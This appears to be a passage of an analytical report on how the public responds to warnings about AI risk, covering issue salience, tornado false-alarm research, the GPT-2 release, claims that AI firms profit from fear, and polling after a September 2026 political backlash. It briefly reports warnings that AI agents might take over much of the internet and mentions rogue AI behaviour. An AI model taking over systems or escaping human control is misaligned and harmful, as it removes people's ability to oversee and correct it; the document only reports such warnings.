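A person can tell a pollster that she wants AI regulated and then vote for a candidate who opposes regulation, because she cares more about prices or health care. Political scientists call the importance people give an issue its salience, and AI has had low salience. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

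When most voters don't care much about an issue, a small group of opponents can outweigh a large majority. Suppose 700 voters in 1,000 favour a rule and 200 oppose it. If 1 in 50 supporters and 1 in 10 opponents would change their vote over it, a candidate who backs the rule gains 14 votes and loses 20. American gun laws are a real example of this problem. In April 2013, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported background checks on all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed.

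A message that leaves support unchanged but doubles the number of people who would base their vote on the issue could do more for a law than one that raises support by a few points. Most of the AI experiments measured beliefs or support, not how much the issue matters to people. The test by Trippenbach and colleagues came closest to measuring this, since it was meant to find messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but it did not record whether anyone did.

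News of a specific harm may draw more public attention to AI rules than expert warnings or summits do. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the 2023 letter calling for a pause, the statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The story had an identifiable victim and a company that people could hold responsible, which may explain the rise. Searching also takes more effort than answering a survey, so it may be a better sign of interest. But this is one episode, and the searchers may have wanted rules to protect children from chatbots rather than limits on frontier models.

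The effects of a message may also fade quickly. The AI experiments generally asked people for their opinions within minutes of reading the message. In a 2003 study of campaign-finance reform, James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found that the effect of a slanted article had disappeared ten days later. It also disappeared when readers discussed the subject with people who had read an article with the opposite slant. In the 2006 race for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised when and where a candidate's television advertisements ran. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect was gone within about a week.

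In an experiment, people read one article and answer questions, but during a real campaign they would also hear opponents say that the rule will raise prices, eliminate jobs or help China. Companies that oppose the rule can afford to repeat these claims many times. Few researchers have tested messages about AI against such replies. Some conservative men in Engagious's groups worried that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States regulated its own companies. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, but no such agreement exists yet.

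## Do repeated warnings wear out or provoke a backlash?

Over a long campaign, people may stop listening to a warning because the predicted harm has not arrived, because they distrust the person warning them, or because believing the warning has become a sign of belonging to one political party.

False alarms seem to make people somewhat less responsive to weather warnings, though researchers disagree about how much. Critics accuse AI companies of profiting from fear. That motive explains little about why the companies' leaders began to warn about AI, but the accusation could still make people less willing to listen to them. In September 2026 leading Republicans attacked the AI warnings, but there is much less evidence that Republican voters changed their minds.

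### Tornadoes that never come

The US National Weather Service issues a tornado warning when its forecasters think a tornado has formed or is about to. About three in four of these warnings are false alarms. Forecasters have long feared that so many false alarms will lead people to stop taking shelter.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect in American casualties from 1986 to 2004. They compared places with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings with no tornado. They estimated that, other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of earlier warnings, so issuing warnings more readily would cover more tornadoes without reducing casualties overall.

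Casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado event about what they had done. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. But respondents had little idea how common false alarms were. Asked to rate the frequency from 1 (never) to 10 (very frequent), 65% chose 1 or 2, although in most of the areas more than half of the warnings were false alarms. A false alarm rate that people don't notice seems unlikely to make them complacent, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result.

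In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States across four surveys and found that the actual share of warnings that were false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But about 87% of warnings in the average respondent's county were false alarms, and in about 30% of cases every warning had been false. Few respondents lived anywhere with reliable warnings, which makes it harder to tell whether reliability matters.

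An experiment can vary false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), students managed a company that keeps roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. At a 20% chance of freezing, the expected penalty (0.2 × $5,000) equals the $1,000 price of the salt, so the best policy is to salt whenever the chance is 20% or more.

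Most of the students also got advice from a computer, which LeClerc set to recommend salting at a different chance of freezing in each group. In the table, a compliance score of 1 means the students acted just as they would have without the advice.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer recommended salt | Recommendations that were false alarms | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
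| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Even at the 20% setting, which gave the best possible advice, almost two in three warnings were false alarms. Students trusted the computer slightly more when it gave fewer false alarms, but they followed its advice most at the two middle settings. At the 40% setting, it gave no warning on 11 of the 18 nights when the roads froze, and its advice had no influence on the students.

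Telling students the chance of freezing worked better than reducing false alarms. With the computer set at 20%, giving them this information raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20, whereas reducing false alarms by moving the setting to 30% made no significant difference. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) concluded in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* that very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but that a slight reduction did little. The students were playing for a few dollars, though, and were in no danger.

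### GPT-2 and the open letters of 2023

Critics of AI warnings often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Alexander describes Dario Amodei, a senior researcher at OpenAI in those years, as "anxious to the point of paranoia" about releasing the company's work.

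Many researchers took the episode for a false alarm or a publicity stunt. OpenAI's 2019 warning was premature and exaggerated what GPT-2 itself could do, but it described a kind of misuse that later happened with better models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations from using its models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them. The 2019 precaution also cost OpenAI little money, since it was not yet selling its language models.

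In March 2023, an open letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity" called for a six-month pause, and the one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. No major developer paused, and no catastrophe happened. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, used this history in a Fortune commentary, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). It begins with rogue AI behaviour and frightened experts, then reveals that the scene is from three and a half years earlier.

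A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against a warning that one is possible but unlikely in any given year. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year, another puts it at 0.1%, and a listener thinks they are equally likely to be right. After three years without a catastrophe, she should still give the more worried expert a 49% chance of being right, because both experts thought three such years were very likely. If the more worried expert had said 50% a year, that chance would drop to about 11%.

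The listener can do this only if the expert gives odds or a date. A warning with neither is very hard to refute, but it also gives people no way to check whether the speaker is reliable. Some warnings in 2026 did include a time frame. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September debate, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei said that a swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. If September 2027 passes without such a takeover, critics will have a better case than they had against the letters of 2023. Even then, the warning might have helped prevent a takeover by prompting developers to take precautions.

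The weather research applies only loosely to AI. Forecasters issue many warnings about the same kind of event, and people can look outside to see whether it has happened. Warnings about AI come from many speakers, concern many different harms and seldom include instructions for the listener. The public also showed little sign of tiring of them. In Pew's polls, concern about AI stayed level from 2023 to 2025, although no catastrophe occurred.

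Listeners may also hold one person's false alarm against another. In interviews by Trainor and colleagues, many people defined a false alarm as a reasonable warning that turned out wrong, but 35% defined it as a warning that nobody had good reason to give, and some of them spoke of lies. People who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. On 21 September 2026, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as coming from "the same people" who had said that everyone would be dead, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). Someone who groups all such speakers together can hold other people's failed predictions against AI researchers.

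### Do AI companies profit from fear?

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to achieve regulatory capture. The term usually means that an industry has gained control of its regulator, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening people into supporting rules that would hold back start-ups.

Companies sometimes seek regulation for their own advantage. In 2009 Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, supported a law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand. But smoking was dangerous, and most public-health groups also supported the law. So a company's motive for seeking a rule is a poor guide to whether the rule is needed.

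The rules that Anthropic has supported don't fit the charge well. The main duties in California's law on frontier AI apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which includes Anthropic but not most start-ups. Anthropic was also the first developer to lose products because of the government's new alarm. The Commerce Department made it withdraw two models in June 2026. Its proposal for compulsory outside testing fits the charge better, because smaller rivals would find the testing harder to afford.

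Trump's criticism conflicts with Sacks's. Sacks thought regulation would make Anthropic stronger, whereas Trump thought strict regulation would ruin the companies asking for it. In a post on 14 September, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). They could both be right only if they mean different rules.

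Serazio makes a different criticism, that warnings about AI's dangers help to sell it, whether or not the speaker intends this. In his view, investors want to believe that they are buying the most powerful technology in history, and a machine that could end civilisation would surely be able to do routine work such as answering emails. He noted in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar share offerings. He accepts that the risks may be real.

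Alexander rejects all such theories. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders were worried before they had anything to sell, and that such a corporate plot would be stupid. He cites surveys of researchers, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now campaign about the danger, while LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. As evidence that Amodei was already worried in 2013, Alexander cites a 62-page record of a debate about AI risk.

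This is strong evidence that the leaders did not invent their fears to sell a product. Hinton is a less independent witness than Alexander suggests, because he had worked at Google for about ten years, but this doesn't apply to Bengio. But sincerity doesn't refute Serazio's argument, because investors may prefer to fund founders who sincerely believe their technology could change everything, including those who fear it.

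The evidence on whether fear sells AI is mixed. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. If companies thought that talk of extinction attracted ordinary customers, they would probably mention it in their advertising. Agence France-Presse reported that share prices fell when alarm grew in mid-September. However, Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day it announced a delay for safety reasons, and by warning about Claude Mythos, the company also told banks and software companies how good the model was at finding security flaws. Warnings probably help sales when they demonstrate an ability that customers want, but warnings about extinction probably do little.

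### How self-interest affects persuasion

Listeners will respond to the motives they think the executives have, whatever the real ones are. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams told people that arguments about the powers of the courts came from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, against his own interest.

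Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found something similar in 1978, using a politician's speech that attacked a company for polluting a river. The speech persuaded people more when they believed the politician had a pro-business background or was addressing a pro-business audience. They seem to have reasoned that only the facts could have made him say it.

An AI executive who warns about AI could benefit from the same reasoning. A listener who thinks warnings drive customers away will think the executive is speaking against his own interest, while one who agrees with Sacks or Serazio will hear a sales pitch. Suspicion of a sales pitch may be why the executives' warnings failed to convince the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups, though nobody asked the participants about motives. An experiment could test whether perceived motives matter by giving people the same warning from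 the same executive, and telling some that it would cost the company money and others that it would bring money in.

People still give some weight to a speaker they know has a conflict of interest. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with advice from people who earned more if the guess was high. Guessers who knew about this arrangement discounted the advice, but not by enough, partly because the advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose it. Accusations of profiteering may therefore lead people to discount a warning but not ignore it.

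Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars when he resigned, but his critics claimed that somebody else was paying for the campaign.

### The reaction of September 2026

Amodei called for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. On Sunday, Trump described people who wanted to slow AI as a negative force, and on Monday he published six posts on the subject. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the fear of AI destroying the world was even wilder than the "Global Warming Scam" or the investigation into his links with Russia, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). He accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel", called opponents of AI traitors, and said the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Vice-President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson supported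 him, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

Trump mostly told his supporters which side they were on by linking AI safety to causes they already rejected. He offered little argument that the danger was small. Around the same time, the White House shared a Pentagon post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much of the research on AI safety.

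Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to trace the source of the attacks. Johnston is not a neutral observer, since he founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns to hold AI companies to account, and published the analysis in Model Republic, a newsletter critical of the industry's lobbying. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected over 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", another was that AI safety is linked to the "woke left", and a third was that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary.

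All nine had circulated before, but each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston attributes much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. The group included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, an industry-linked political group. Johnston also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, and a few on the left who dismissed the fears as company hype. He acknowledges that well-funded groups promote the warnings too.

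The analysis is good evidence that people with a financial interest joined the attacks. It can't show what share of all critics they made up, because Johnston chose accounts that were already promoting the attacks. The spike doesn't prove coordination, because Coxon's posts had 173 million views by late September and were so widely discussed that critics could have responded at the same time without planning to. Johnston did not run the same analysis on accounts that spread the warnings, so we can't compare how organised the two sides were.

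### Did Republican voters follow?

Before September, Republicans and Democrats had similar worries about AI. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), they were almost equally likely to see AI as at least somewhat risky for society. In May and July polls by YouGov (2026), with slightly different wording, majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too fast.

Two polls taken in the week after Trump's posts give different impressions of how divided the parties are on AI. In *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, large majorities of both parties put safety ahead of innovation. A YouGov poll taken a few days later found that Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

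| Poll (2026) | Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May | AI is developing too fast | 77% | 69% | 68% | 9 points |
| YouGov, July | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 65% | 56% | 12 points |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, July | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 87% | 84% | 1 point |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 77% | 73% | 7 points |
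| YouGov, 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% | 24 points |

The 24-point gap in the last row shows that the parties differed in late September, but not that Trump's posts had moved them apart, because there is no August result for the same question. The earlier questions can't be used for comparison, since "very serious" is a stronger opinion than "too fast" or "somewhat risky", and the parties may already have differed in how strongly they felt.

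Many Republicans had also not adopted Trump's position. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77% of them approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of how he was handling AI, and 42% were not sure. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a poll in which people in both parties still worried about AI and 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's record on it. The poll, also described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), found that about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

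One result suggests the opposite. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably at the start of October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Republicans were more favourable than average. Overall, AI may have become slightly more popular during an especially alarming month in the AI debate, though changes of four and six points between two polls could be largely chance.

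### The comparison with climate change

Trump compared AI warnings with climate warnings to discredit them, but the comparison also helps predict how public opinion about AI might change. In 1998 nearly half of Republicans and nearly half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans. Most of the gap opened because more Democrats came to believe it, while the share of Republicans who did fell only a little. A backlash can therefore divide the public by stopping one party from responding to new warnings, even if few people become less worried.

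Politicians seem to have contributed greatly to that division. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins studied American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010 and found that it followed politicians' statements and actions more closely than extreme weather or new science. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later found that decades of news coverage contained many more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican sceptics. They concluded that many Republican voters had become doubtful by reacting against Democrats as well as by listening to their own leaders. Both studies are correlational, but they suggest that a warning's supporters can make it a partisan issue as easily as its opponents can.

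AI had not become a party cause to the same degree by late 2026. Members of both parties had sponsored the bills that followed Coxon's resignation. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a September New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more on the issue. In October, Navigator Research gave Democrats a small lead. Democrats were more worried than Republicans about the environmental effects of every industry in a 2025 poll, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points, according to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*. In September, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) treated AI as a subject on which the parties agreed.

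The backlash clearly changed what leading Republicans said, but its effect on what they did is harder to find. Congress had no agreed plan before Trump's posts, so the posts can't be the main reason no bill passed that month. Fifteen days after the posts, Trump stood outside the White House with AI executives, including Amodei, on the day their companies signed an accord on outside evaluation. The accord was weak, but it suggests that Trump wasn't treating AI risk as a hoax in practice.

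The posts may have more effect on Republicans who have to vote on a bill. They know that most Republican voters want AI to be safe but few will choose a candidate because of it, and that Trump could support a rival in the next primary. In a 2018 experiment on climate change, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found that corrections of false claims were most persuasive when they came from Republican politicians, who spoke against their party's usual position. If Republicans who worry about AI keep quiet for fear of Trump, their voters will hear the warnings mainly from Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027.
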